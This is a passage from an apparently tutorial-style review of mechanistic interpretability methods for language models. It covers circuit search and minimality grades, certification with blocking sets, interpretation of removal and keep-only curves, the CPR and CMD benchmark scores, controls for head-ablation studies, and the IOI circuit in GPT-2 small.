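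If the search visits B before A, it ends with A and C. C survives in any order. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, follow ACDC in working from later layers to earlier ones, and they visit neurons or filters within a layer in order of their labels. If A and B were in the same layer, their labels would therefore determine which one the circuit contained. Visiting components in order of attribution score, lowest first, takes little compute and makes the choice less arbitrary. In the example, B has the smaller effect on the logit difference, so the search would remove B and keep A.

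ACDC's threshold applies to each removal separately, so small losses can add up. A thousand removals that each add a loss of 0.0009 nats all pass a threshold of 0.001, but their losses total 0.9 nats. The final circuit therefore needs its own faithfulness test, however strict the threshold was. A search can avoid this problem by comparing the total loss with a fixed limit at each step, as the 90% rule does.

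Instead of deciding on each edge once, one can train all the decisions together. Every component or edge gets a mask value z between 0 and 1, and passes on the mixture z·a + (1 − z)·a′. Gradient descent then adjusts the masks to minimise

difference between the circuit's output and the full model's + λ · (sum of the masks)

while the model's own weights stay fixed. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. The training also has to push the masks towards 0 or 1, because a half-open edge isn't a circuit and rounding it at the end can change the score.

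Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig, Friedman and Chen introduced in 2024, learns one mask per edge and replaces the values on removed edges with values from a counterfactual prompt. It accounts for interactions among all edges throughout the search, but it needs many training steps and a lot of memory because each component must receive its own mixture of all earlier outputs. DiscoGP, which Yu and colleagues introduced the same year, masks individual weights as well as edges and sets everything it removes to zero, so its circuit must work without activations from the rest of the model. This requirement is stricter than Edge Pruning's, so the sizes of their circuits aren't directly comparable.

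Learned masks don't solve the A-B-C problem. If the training loss hardly changes when one route closes, the penalty closes either A or B, and a small difference in strength or starting values determines which. If the loss depends on each route's contribution to the logits, both can stay open when λ is small enough. Training can also end at a circuit that no small adjustment improves, even though a quite different circuit would be smaller.

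### Grades of minimality

Researchers use "minimal" for several properties of a circuit. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a small network of six parts, v1 to v6. The network takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and combines its parts with XOR, so two equal parts cancel. The parts are v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2, and v6 = 0. Since v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and v6 adds nothing, the network outputs x2. A circuit counts as faithful if it outputs x2 on every input.

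| Grade | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example | Search that reaches it | Tests for 144 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component can't be dropped | v1 to v5 | Binary search | 8 |
| Locally minimal | No single component can be dropped | v1, v2, v3 | Repeated passes until nothing more can go | Up to 10,440 |
| Subset-minimal | No group of components can be dropped | v2, v4 | One pass, if adding components never hurts | 144 |
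| Cardinally minimal | No smaller faithful circuit exists anywhere in the model | v1 | Hitting sets, or trying all subsets | No practical limit in general |

The binary search in the first row fixes an order and looks for a point where removing the first k components is harmless but removing one more breaks the circuit. Each test halves the range, so the search is quick. It guarantees only that one known component is needed, so the resulting circuit may contain many useless ones. Adolfi and colleagues prove that such a quasi-minimal circuit can always be found efficiently. They argue that ACDC is well suited to finding these circuits but unlikely to solve the harder problems, which they think helps explain why ACDC's circuits often contain superfluous parts.

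A paper shows that its circuit is locally minimal by removing each component in turn and finding that the score falls each time. The circuit v1, v2, v3 passes this test because removing either v2 or v3 alone leaves a stray x1, but removing both is harmless. Hadad and colleagues also build a network of ReLU neurons (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) in which two neurons cancel each other exactly. Greedy removal keeps the full network because removing either neuron alone changes the output, even though removing both would not. A language model in which some heads make the right answer less likely could contain similar pairs.

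Such cases can't occur if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. A single greedy pass is then enough for subset-minimality. If the pass kept a component, removing it at that point would have made the circuit unfaithful. The final circuit without that component is a subset of that unfaithful circuit, so by monotonicity it is also unfaithful, and so are all its subsets.

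Ordinary faithfulness scores for language models aren't monotonic, because adding a head that makes the right answer less likely can push a passing circuit below the threshold. Researchers who use greedy removal should therefore try removing pairs or larger groups of components from the final circuit before claiming that it is more than locally minimal.

Even the strongest grade does not imply uniqueness, since A with C and B with C are both cardinally minimal in the A-B-C model.

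### Certificates and lower bounds

Proving that a circuit is the smallest requires showing that every smaller one fails. Hadad and colleagues do this with what they call blocking sets. When faithfulness is monotonic, a blocking set is a group of components whose removal from the full model breaks the task. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, because otherwise it would be a subset of the components left in a model that fails the task. The smallest set that includes a member of every blocking set, known as a minimum hitting set, is therefore a smallest faithful circuit.

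Even an incomplete list of blocking sets gives a lower bound on circuit size. In the A-B-C model, removing components one at a time shows that {C} is a blocking set. The smallest hitting set is then {C}, so any circuit needs at least one component. C alone scores 50% and fails, so the search continues with pairs. Removing A and B together also breaks the task, so {A, B} is a second blocking set. A hitting set must now contain C and either A or B, which raises the bound to two. Such a pair passes the test, so the smallest circuit has two components.

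The bound is never too high, but it can be too low if the search stops early. If three routes are interchangeable, only removing all three at once shows that the circuit needs at least one of them. For 144 heads, testing every group of up to three takes almost 500,000 runs. That is feasible for a small model and a score that is quick to compute, but there are soon too many groups to test at sizes of four or more. Computing a minimum hitting set is also NP-complete, though existing solvers can often find one in practice.

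Hadad and colleagues combine these searches with neural network verification, which uses mathematical bounds to prove that a property holds for every input in a continuous region. They require

| circuit(z, with the rest set to h(z′)) − model(z) | ≤ δ

for every input z near a given image x and every z′ in an equal or slightly larger region around x. Here h(z′) stands for the activations that z′ produces outside the circuit, and for classifiers the compared output is the logit of the right class. To check this, they connect copies of the network into one larger network and pass it to a verifier called α,β-CROWN.

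The requirement also makes monotonicity plausible. Adding a component to the circuit replaces an arbitrary permitted value with the component's real one. If the real value was already among the permitted ones, a circuit that passed for all of them must still pass. The proof also requires that any mixture of activations from different permitted inputs could come from a single permitted input. Real networks don't automatically satisfy this condition.

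Certification takes a lot of computation even on tiny networks. The next table compares circuits that the greedy pass found by checking a few sample images with circuits it found by certifying every step. Both methods set the rest of the network to zero, and the requirement here covers only changes to the input. Each circuit has to explain three images, which in the classification tasks all belong to the same class.

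| Network | Components | Circuit size, samples only | Share of these that hold throughout the region | Circuit size, certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
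| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sample-based search took less than half a second on average. Most of its circuits failed on inputs almost indistinguishable from the ones it had checked, and certification fixed this by adding one to three components. These failures are a reason to test any circuit on prompts not used in the search, although nobody has shown that circuits for a language task fail as often.

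Hadad and colleagues tested minimality only on the MNIST network, with one image per circuit and 50 images in total. They tried removing groups of up to three neurons, which already required thousands of verification queries per image. No circuit was smaller than its lower bound, and some greedy circuits matched the bound exactly. Some hitting sets met the faithfulness requirement themselves, which certified them as smallest. The binary search finished first but returned larger circuits. In one run, which they excluded, the empty circuit passed because the tolerance was too loose for that image. A certificate of minimality is therefore informative only if the faithfulness requirement is strict enough.

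All of this evidence comes from image networks with at most 72 components. Hadad and colleagues list transformers among the remaining challenges for verification, so no one can yet certify a smallest circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small. Researchers can still use blocking sets with an ordinary score on a fixed set of prompts, but without monotonicity the resulting number is a heuristic guide to the smallest circuit's size rather than a guaranteed bound.

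### Searching for sets with built-in redundancy

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, try to include redundancy in the definition of the circuit. Their (K, ε)-minimum sufficient head circuit is the smallest set H of attention heads such that the model does badly without H, but recovers when one puts back any K heads from H. With M for the full model, S for the score and B for a baseline model with many heads ablated, "recovers" means reaching

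S(B) + ε · (S(M) − S(B))

A and B in the A-B-C model fit this idea with K = 1, because the model fails when both are removed and recovers when either is restored. A search for such sets would return A and B together, whereas greedy removal drops one of them.

The definition doesn't fully achieve this, however. Any set of exactly K heads passes the recovery condition automatically, because putting back K of its heads restores the full model, and a set with fewer than K heads has no K-head subsets to test. For sets of K or fewer heads, then, only the requirement that the model does badly without H can rule a set out. In the example, C alone meets both requirements for K = 1 and is smaller than the pair, so the smallest set is C, which again leaves out the redundant routes.

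"Sufficient" also has a different meaning here, because the test restores K heads to a model in which everything outside H still runs. The test doesn't show that H, or any K heads from it, could perform the task with the rest of the model ablated.

Chowdhary and colleagues applied a randomised search to Gemma-9B, a language model from Google with nine billion parameters. They used three tasks: telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, right from wrong sums, and right from wrong answers to short word problems. The search works as follows:

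1. Ablate all heads in five adjacent layers, slide this window through the model, and score each layer by the smallest drop among the windows that include it.
2. Take all heads in the most sensitive quarter of the layers as candidates. The model without them is the baseline.
3. Draw ten random subsets, each containing half the candidates, and add each one to the baseline.
4. If the worst subset falls short of the threshold, delete all its heads from the candidates. If even the worst one passes, halve the subset size.
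5. Repeat the last two steps until the subsets contain K = 10 heads and the worst one passes.

This search needs far fewer runs than testing every group of heads, but the fourth step can discard a useful head because it was drawn with useless ones. At the start, that step can delete half the candidates at once. Chowdhary and colleagues derive a bound on how many useless subsets survive, assuming that a subset with too large a share of low-impact heads always fails. The chance that all ten samples miss such subsets is at most exp(−2NK·d²), where N is the number of samples and d is the gap between the share of low-impact heads among the candidates and the share that a subset can tolerate. With their settings, a gap of 0.3 makes this chance negligible, but a gap of 0.05 gives a bound of only 61%. The bound doesn't cover useful heads that the search deletes by mistake.

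Chowdhary and colleagues take the model's final-layer vector at the end of the text, reduce it to at most five dimensions, and train a linear classifier to separate right from wrong examples. The score is the classifier's accuracy, not the model's own. It measures whether the information is present in a simple form, but the model may not use it when it answers.

| Task | Full model | Without the candidate heads | Threshold for "sufficient" at ε = 0.25 |
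|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Grammar | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Word problems | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The thresholds follow from the formula and the median scores. A set of heads counts as sufficient for sums if the classifier gets at least 66% right, compared with 99% for the full model and 50% for guessing. Most readers would take "sufficient" to mean something much stronger.

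Across 20 runs, Chowdhary and colleagues' search selected heads for grammar mainly in layers 0 to 6, and heads for word problems mainly in layers 0 to 3 and 11 to 20. The heads for sums were spread over the whole model. The overlap between grammar and sums was about 20% when they included weaker heads. With a stricter cut-off it fell to about 9%, compared with 10% for sums and word problems. That difference of one percentage point is too small to support their interpretation that the stricter cut-off reverses which tasks share important heads. The most frequently selected heads hardly overlapped between tasks. Selections also varied from run to run, which they take as a sign that each task may have several equivalent circuits. The experiment is better evidence about which regions of the model matter for each task than about the smallest number of heads that can perform it.

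## Reading a curve of accuracy against components removed or kept

Any ranking of components defines a series of nested circuits, such as the top component, the top two and the top five. Researchers can score every circuit in the series and plot the score against circuit size, rather than choosing one cut-off. For a removal curve, they ablate only the top n components, so the curve starts at the intact model's score and ends at the fully ablated model's. For a keep-only curve, they ablate everything except the top n, and the curve runs between the same two scores in the opposite direction.

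Some papers remove the least important components first. Removing the 20 lowest-ranked of 100 components is the same experiment as keeping the top 80, so the plot is a keep-only curve drawn backwards, even if its axis is labelled "heads removed". A long flat start shows only that the lowest-ranked components are dispensable.

### What each curve can show

A steep removal curve shows that the model needs the top-ranked components, but not that they can do the task on their own. In the A-B-C model, C ranks first, and ablating it drops accuracy to chance in one step, yet keeping only C also leaves accuracy at chance. In a real model, any early component that many later ones read from can produce the same result.

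The opposite case is a model with two separate ten-component routes to the answer. Keeping one route preserves the full score, and removing one route costs nothing. It therefore helps to draw both curves from the same ranking:

| Removal curve | Keep-only curve | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Falls fast | Rises fast | A small set is both needed and nearly enough |
| Falls fast | Rises slowly | The model needs the set, but the set relies on many other components |
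| Falls slowly | Rises fast | The set is nearly enough, but other components can replace it |
| Falls slowly | Rises slowly | Many components share the work, or the ranking is poor |

The curves alone can't distinguish between the two explanations in the last row. Trying a second ranking method can help. If it gives much steeper curves, the first ranking was at fault.

### Cliffs, plateaus, slopes and rises

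Accuracy can drop suddenly on a removal curve even when every component removed contributes equally, so a sudden drop doesn't prove that the last component removed was essential. Suppose 40 components each add 0.1 to the logit difference on every prompt and the rest of the model subtracts 1.0, so the intact difference is 3.0. Removing the 40 one by one lowers the difference in a straight line, but accuracy stays at 100% through the 29th removal, when the difference is still 0.1, and is 0% from the 31st. Plotting the logit difference beside the accuracy shows the steady decline.

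A plateau on a removal curve can mean that the components removed there do nothing for the task, that other components make up for their loss (self-repair), or that the score has already reached its floor. On a keep-only curve, a plateau just below the intact model's score means that the components still left out add little. A plateau near chance followed by a jump usually means that the circuit was missing a part that the ranking had placed too low.

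A slow, steady decline in accuracy is consistent with a task to which many components contribute a little, like the roughly ninety readers that Gao and Gao found in Qwen3-4B. An uninformative ranking of components also produces a steady decline, as does averaging over prompts that depend on different components. For example, if each of ten templates depends on its own single component, ablating those ten components one after another lowers average accuracy in ten even steps, even though accuracy on each template drops all at once. Separate curves for each template would reveal this.

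A keep-only curve can rise above the intact model's score while components that push against the right answer are off, then fall back as they are turned on. Some circuits for in-context learning outscore the intact model in this way. The ranking of components affects where the rise appears. Ranking by signed effect puts the suppressing components last, so the curve peaks before the end. Ranking by absolute effect mixes them in with the helpful ones, and the curve may hardly rise above the intact score.

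### A worked keep-only curve

An invented model has 100 components and chooses between two answers. It scores 96% intact and 50% with every component ablated. The next part explains the last two columns of the table.

| Components kept | Accuracy | Faithfulness | Area under the curve since the previous row | Area between the curve and 1 since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | | |
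| 1 | 52% | 0.04 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 74% | 0.52 | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.89 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 94% | 0.96 | 0.092 | 0.008 |
| 50 | 97% | 1.02 | 0.297 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 96% | 1 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Total | | | 0.94 | 0.076 |

A paper might summarise this curve as "n components give 90% of the model's accuracy". Ninety percent of the raw accuracy is 0.9 × 96 = 86.4%. Linear interpolation between the points at 5 and 10 components puts this at 5 + 5 × (86.4 − 74)/17, or about 9 components. Ninety percent of the accuracy above chance is 50 + 0.9 × 46 = 91.4%, which the curve reaches at about 11 components.

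The two rules give similar counts here, 9 and 11, because the curve is steep, but they can differ much more. If the requirement is half of the raw accuracy, or 48%, the empty circuit meets it, while reaching half of the above-chance accuracy takes nearly five components. Raising the requirement from 90% to 95% of the above-chance accuracy increases the count from about 11 to 19, because the curve is already flattening.

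Interpolation is a guess about accuracy at untested sizes. Accuracy might jump from 74% to 91% when the sixth component is added, in which case reaching 86.4% would take six components. A researcher whose main result is a number of components should test every size around the threshold.

The top-ranked component adds only two points by itself, while the next four together add 22, so a component can rank first and still be nearly useless alone. The rise to 97% at 50 components looks like the effect of suppressing components in the lower half of the ranking, but with 200 test prompts, a rise this small could easily be noise.

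### One number for the whole curve: CPR and CMD

Comparing two search methods at a single size can favour whichever happens to do well there. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark therefore scores the whole keep-only curve. Mueller and colleagues define two scores, where f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit with a share k of the model's edges:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, both from k = 0 to k = 1

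The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. Outperforming the model improves a circuit's CPR but worsens its CMD, because the circuit is not behaving like the model.

In practice, one measures faithfulness at a few sizes and joins the points with straight lines. Each stretch contributes its width times its average height. The last stretch of the invented curve contributes 0.5 × (1.02 + 1)/2 = 0.505. Adding up the six stretches gives a CPR of about 0.94 and a CMD of about 0.076.

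Circuits larger than half the model contribute 54% of that CPR, and circuits of up to ten components contribute only 5%, even though the experiment is done to study small circuits. CMD gives small circuits more weight in this example, with 70% of it coming from circuits of up to ten components, where the curve is furthest from 1.

The benchmark measures faithfulness by logit difference at ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. Seven of the ten are at or below 10%, but they span only a tenth of the axis. Suppose one method first reaches a faithfulness of 1 at 1% of the edges and another at 10%, and each scores 0 below that size. The second method's circuits are ten times as large, but its CPR and CMD are each worse by only about 0.07.

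The large gap between 50% and 100% also means that circuits with a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 50% still get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, because the rule draws a line from 0 at half the model to 1 at the full model. The benchmark's random circuits get nearly all of their credit from that line. They score 0.25 to 0.32 on CPR and 0.68 to 0.75 on CMD, so a CPR of 0.3 is within the range for random circuits.

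These are some of the results for IOI:

| Ranking method | GPT-2 small, CMD | GPT-2 small, CPR | Qwen2.5-0.5B, CMD | Qwen2.5-0.5B, CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Ablating each edge in turn | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 1.21 |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG, edges | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| Integrated gradients, neurons | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
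| Learned mask, edges | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

CPR and CMD are measured on different circuits, so a CPR of 2.30 can appear beside a CMD of 0.02. If the circuits were the same, an average faithfulness of 2.30 would mean an average distance from 1 of at least 1.30. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues keep the edges with the highest signed scores, which leaves out suppressing edges. For CMD, they keep the edges with the largest absolute scores. This choice matters a lot for attribution patching on Qwen, where the same scores give a decent CMD but a CPR no better than random.

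EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark's tasks and models. Ablating each edge in turn was not reliably better than the gradient estimates, although it measures the effect they approximate. Mueller and colleagues offer two reasons. Ablating each edge was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and the effect of ablating one edge alone may not predict the effect of ablating many together. The learned mask accounts for interactions between edges, but it did not come first overall either. Circuits found with counterfactual outputs beat those found with means or optimised constants, which is unsurprising because the benchmark also ablates with counterfactual outputs.

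Circuits made of nodes or neurons did poorly, partly because of how the benchmark measures size. Keeping a node counts as keeping all its outgoing edges, so a node circuit reaches the size limit quickly. The result is about how compact a circuit is in edges, so it doesn't show that ranking heads is a bad way to find the important ones.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit and scored each method on how well it ranks that circuit's edges above the others, where 1 is a perfect ranking and about 0.5 is a random one. EAP-IG scored 0.71, simple attribution patching with mean ablation scored 0.78, and ablating edges one by one scored 0.28. So the method with the best faithfulness curves isn't necessarily the best at recovering the true circuit, although one small model is limited evidence. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a community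 competition built on the same benchmark, whose leaderboard is still open to new methods.

### Removing heads from a translation model and BERT

Plots of performance against heads removed are older than most work on circuits. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, tested whether trained transformers need all their heads. They used an English-to-French translation model with 288 heads and BERT, a model with 144 heads that Google released in 2018. They trained BERT further to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

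They first set heads to zero one at a time. Of the 96 heads in the translation model's encoder (the half that reads the source sentence), only eight changed the translation score significantly, and removing four of those improved it. They then ranked all heads by how much a small change in each head's strength affected the loss, and removed them in steps of 10%, least important first. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeably hurting performance, but it dropped sharply after that.

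If we read these results as keep-only curves, the top 80% of heads suffice in one model and the top 60% in the other, with all MLP layers running. This shows that some heads are dispensable, but it doesn't support a claim that a few heads are enough. Michel and colleagues themselves say that most heads have to stay. The scores also measure general translation and inference, which presumably need many more heads than choosing between two names.

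A single curve over all heads can hide large differences between kinds of heads. Michel and colleagues pruned each kind separately in a model that translates English into French. Translation quality collapsed once they removed more than 60% of the heads that link the French output to the English input, but the model still produced reasonable translations after they removed 80% of either of the other two kinds.

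They also plotted the curve at different points in a smaller translation model's training. In the first two epochs (passes through the training data), the score fell in proportion to the share of heads removed, so the ranking hardly mattered. From the tenth epoch, the model kept 85–90% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed. A straight slope can mean that no heads have become more important than others yet.

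### Two kinds of heads for learning from examples

Removal curves are most useful when they compare rival explanations. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares two kinds of heads that had been proposed as the mechanism for learning a task from examples in the prompt. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which lets the model continue a repeated sequence. A function-vector head writes a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. Adding this representation as the model processes a prompt without useful examples can make it perform the task.

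Yin and Steinhardt scored every attention head in 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, both as an induction head and as a function-vector head. For each ranking, they removed the top 1% to 20% of heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and plotted the effect on accuracy. They plotted a third curve for randomly chosen heads. Each prompt had ten examples and one query. Removing function-vector heads hurt accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models, and removing induction heads hurt it more than removing random heads.

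Judging from these curves alone, both induction heads and function-vector heads seem to matter, but heads' scores on the two measures are correlated. Few heads were in the top 2% on both, yet a typical top function-vector head also ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score. The two rankings share more heads further down, so the curves converge even if the two mechanisms are not equally important.

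Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations with an exclusion rule. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any in the top 2% by function-vector score, and vice versa. In models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still did substantial damage. Most of the apparent effect of induction heads had come from heads that scored highly on both measures.

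This is good evidence that accuracy depends more on the function-vector heads, but it doesn't show that they are enough by themselves. Yin and Steinhardt note that a model with its top 2% of function-vector heads intact still performs reasonably well without many of its induction heads. But at least 80% of all heads and every MLP layer were running in that experiment. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, and measuring what those 20 can do alone would require a keep-only curve.

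### A jump at the fifth head in a jet tagger

The third example comes from particle physics. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer to distinguish jets (sprays of particles in a collider) produced by top quarks from those produced by lighter quarks and gluons. The layers they studied have 16 attention heads. The score is the AUC, the probability that the model rates a random top-quark jet above a random jet of the other kind, so guessing gives 0.5. The full model scores 0.979.

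The circuit consists of the six heads that had the largest effects when each head was set to zero in turn. The keep-only curve adds these six one at a time. L0H1 means head 1 in layer 0, with layers and heads both numbered from zero.

| Heads kept | Head added | AUC | As a share of the full model's AUC | Rescaled (0.5 = 0, full model = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L0H1 | 0.868 | 88.6% | 0.77 |
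| 2 | L3H3 | 0.892 | 91.1% | 0.82 |
| 3 | L1H0 | 0.905 | 92.5% | 0.85 |
| 4 | L0H2 | 0.909 | 92.8% | 0.85 |
| 5 | L1H3 | 0.947 | 96.7% | 0.93 |
| 6 | L1H1 | 0.953 | 97.3% | 0.94 |

Rai and Ganguly report that the six heads recover 97.3% of the full model's AUC, or 94% after rescaling so that guessing, an AUC of 0.5, counts as zero. Even 94% may be too high, because the model might score above 0.5 with all 16 heads removed. The curve starts at one head, so it doesn't include that score, but a simple classifier trained on the model's initial embeddings, before any attention, already reaches 0.918.

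The fourth head adds almost nothing, but the fifth raises the AUC from 0.909 to 0.947. Rai and Ganguly attribute this to L1H3 being a relay, which works only when the heads that supply its input are already in the circuit. This is plausible, and A behaves the same way in the A-B-C model, where it is useless until C is present.

The order in which Rai and Ganguly added the heads may explain part of the jump, though. In the single-head ablations, L1H3 had the second-largest effect of all 16 heads, almost equal to L0H1's. They added it fifth only because they ranked the heads by a different measure, the effect of pasting a head's output from a normal run into a run on a corrupted jet. Adding L1H3 directly after L0H1 would show whether it needs the other three heads, but they tried only one order.

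Their ablations of pairs do not settle the question either. For every pair of circuit heads in the same layer, they report the same loss, to within rounding, for removing both heads as for removing just one. This could happen if their code switched off only one head of each pair. It is unclear whether the keep-only curve uses the same code.

Rai and Ganguly tested 200 random sets of six heads, keeping only the heads in each set. The average AUC was 0.869, about the same as L0H1 alone, and eight sets did at least as well as the circuit. If the sample is representative, so would about 320 of the 8,008 possible six-head sets. The circuit is better than most sets of its size, but the 97.3% by itself is weak evidence that these six heads are special.

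### Controls to ask for

Any model will break if enough of it is removed, so a removal curve needs a comparison with removing random heads. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) provides one for 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to complete abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. Removing the 12.5% of heads with the highest attribution scores lowered accuracy by an average of 43 percentage points more than removing the same number of random heads.

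Comparison with the random curve can also reverse the interpretation of a result. Some heads, which Pinier and colleagues call novelty heads, attend to the symbol that appears only once. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 800 heads that best fit this profile, out of 5,120, lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%. Removing 800 random heads typically left accuracy below 50%, so removing the novelty heads did less harm than random removal, although the drop alone would suggest that they make a modest contribution. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, also found a class of heads whose removal does less harm than random removal.

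The number of random orders limits what one can conclude. Pinier and colleagues used five per model, so a ranking no better than random would still do the most damage of the six orders one time in six. Their evidence comes from the size of the gap and its repetition in all 17 models. For a single model with a small gap, a hundred or more random orders would be better.

Heads in some layers matter more than heads in others, regardless of what they do for the task. A layer-matched random set controls for this by drawing the same number of heads from each layer as the proposed set has there. Pinier and colleagues did not match their main random orders by layer, and they acknowledge that matching would help separate the effect of the choice of heads from the effect of their location.

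One follow-up experiment shows how much the layers of the removed heads can matter. In the main curves, removing novelty heads did less harm than removing repetition heads, which attend to repeated symbols. The follow-up removed 130 heads of each type, separately, from roughly the same layers. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points without the repetition heads and by 15 points without the novelty heads, nearly twice the loss from removing 800 novelty heads in the main experiment. The matching was imperfect, since most of the novelty heads came from a neighbouring layer. Even so, the small effect of novelty heads in the main curve may be due in large part to the layers they are in.

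For the jet tagger, a layer-matched control would be easy. The circuit has two heads in layer 0, three in layer 1 and one in layer 3, and each layer has four heads. Only 96 sets of heads match these counts, so one could test them all and report the circuit's exact rank among them.

**Held-out prompts.** A ranking reflects quirks of the prompts used to produce it, so the curve has to be measured on other prompts. How different they should be depends on the claim. For IOI, Mueller and colleagues' private test set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. Scores hardly changed, which suggests that the rankings don't depend on particular names. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks, 26 to score the function-vector heads and 19 others to draw the curves. Michel and colleagues tested a stronger version of their claim, that a whole layer needs only one head, by choosing the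 head on one dataset and testing it on another. The claim held for every layer of BERT but for only half the layers of the translation model.

With 200 prompts, an accuracy of 96% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly plus or minus 3 points, and an accuracy near 50% has one of about plus or minus 7. Many small bumps on published curves are within that range. Two points on a curve use the same prompts, so a better way to compare them is to resample the prompts and recompute the difference each time. The resulting interval is usually narrower than one that treats the two accuracies as independent.

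Such intervals measure only the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts. Rai and Ganguly's interval for the six-head circuit, 0.951 to 0.954, is very narrow because they tested on 50,000 jets. It doesn't measure how much the circuit would change with a different training run or a different sample for the ranking. However, they repeated the single-head ablations on five separately trained models and found the same six heads at the top each time, which is more reassuring than the interval.

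A steep removal curve can mean that the model has lost a general ability, such as answering in the requested format. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 125 heads in the order given by Pinier and colleagues' attribution ranking lowered accuracy below 25%, the rate for guessing among the four options, and removing 800 lowered it to zero. They counted an answer as right only if it was the most probable token in the vocabulary. A model that could no longer follow the pattern but still picked an option would get about a quarter right, so a score of zero suggests that it had stopped picking options sensibly. Scoring only the four options against one another would help separate the two kinds of failure.

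The more general check is to remove the same heads and measure an unrelated task that the intact model does about equally well. If both scores fall together, the heads are probably not specific to the first task. Yin and Steinhardt's second measure, which works this way, is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of an ordinary text than the 50th. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this benefit more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. Removing function-vector heads had the larger effect on accuracy with examples in the prompt. If removing one group had simply done more general damage to the model, that group would have had the larger effect on both measures.

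## Testing whether a proposed circuit is sufficient, complete and minimal

Removal and keep-only curves cover circuits of many sizes, but researchers who settle on one circuit have to show that it can do the task, contains everything the model uses for the task, and has no superfluous parts. Wang and colleagues defined a test for each requirement and applied all three to the circuit they found for IOI in GPT-2 small, with mixed results. That circuit is probably still the most closely examined one in a language model.

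### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit implements a three-step algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

They traced the circuit backwards from the output. First they replaced each head's direct contribution to the output, one head at a time, with its value on a counterfactual prompt, while holding all other heads at their normal values. Doing this to a few heads in the last layers changed the logit difference a lot. They then searched in the same way for earlier heads that affect where those heads attend, and continued towards the first layers. This produced 26 heads in seven classes. In their notation, 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

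| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Send the same signal by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, read this signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
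| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" too, but lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Write the name mainly when the name movers are off |

Wang and colleagues checked several of these roles separately. To test whether name movers copy names in general, they calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they pasted in outputs from altered prompts to find out what the heads pass on. The resulting logit difference was close to

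2.31 · (position signal) + 0.99 · (name signal)

where each signal is 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and the name signal is 0 if the name is random. The name movers therefore rely more on where the repeated name first occurred than on which name it was.

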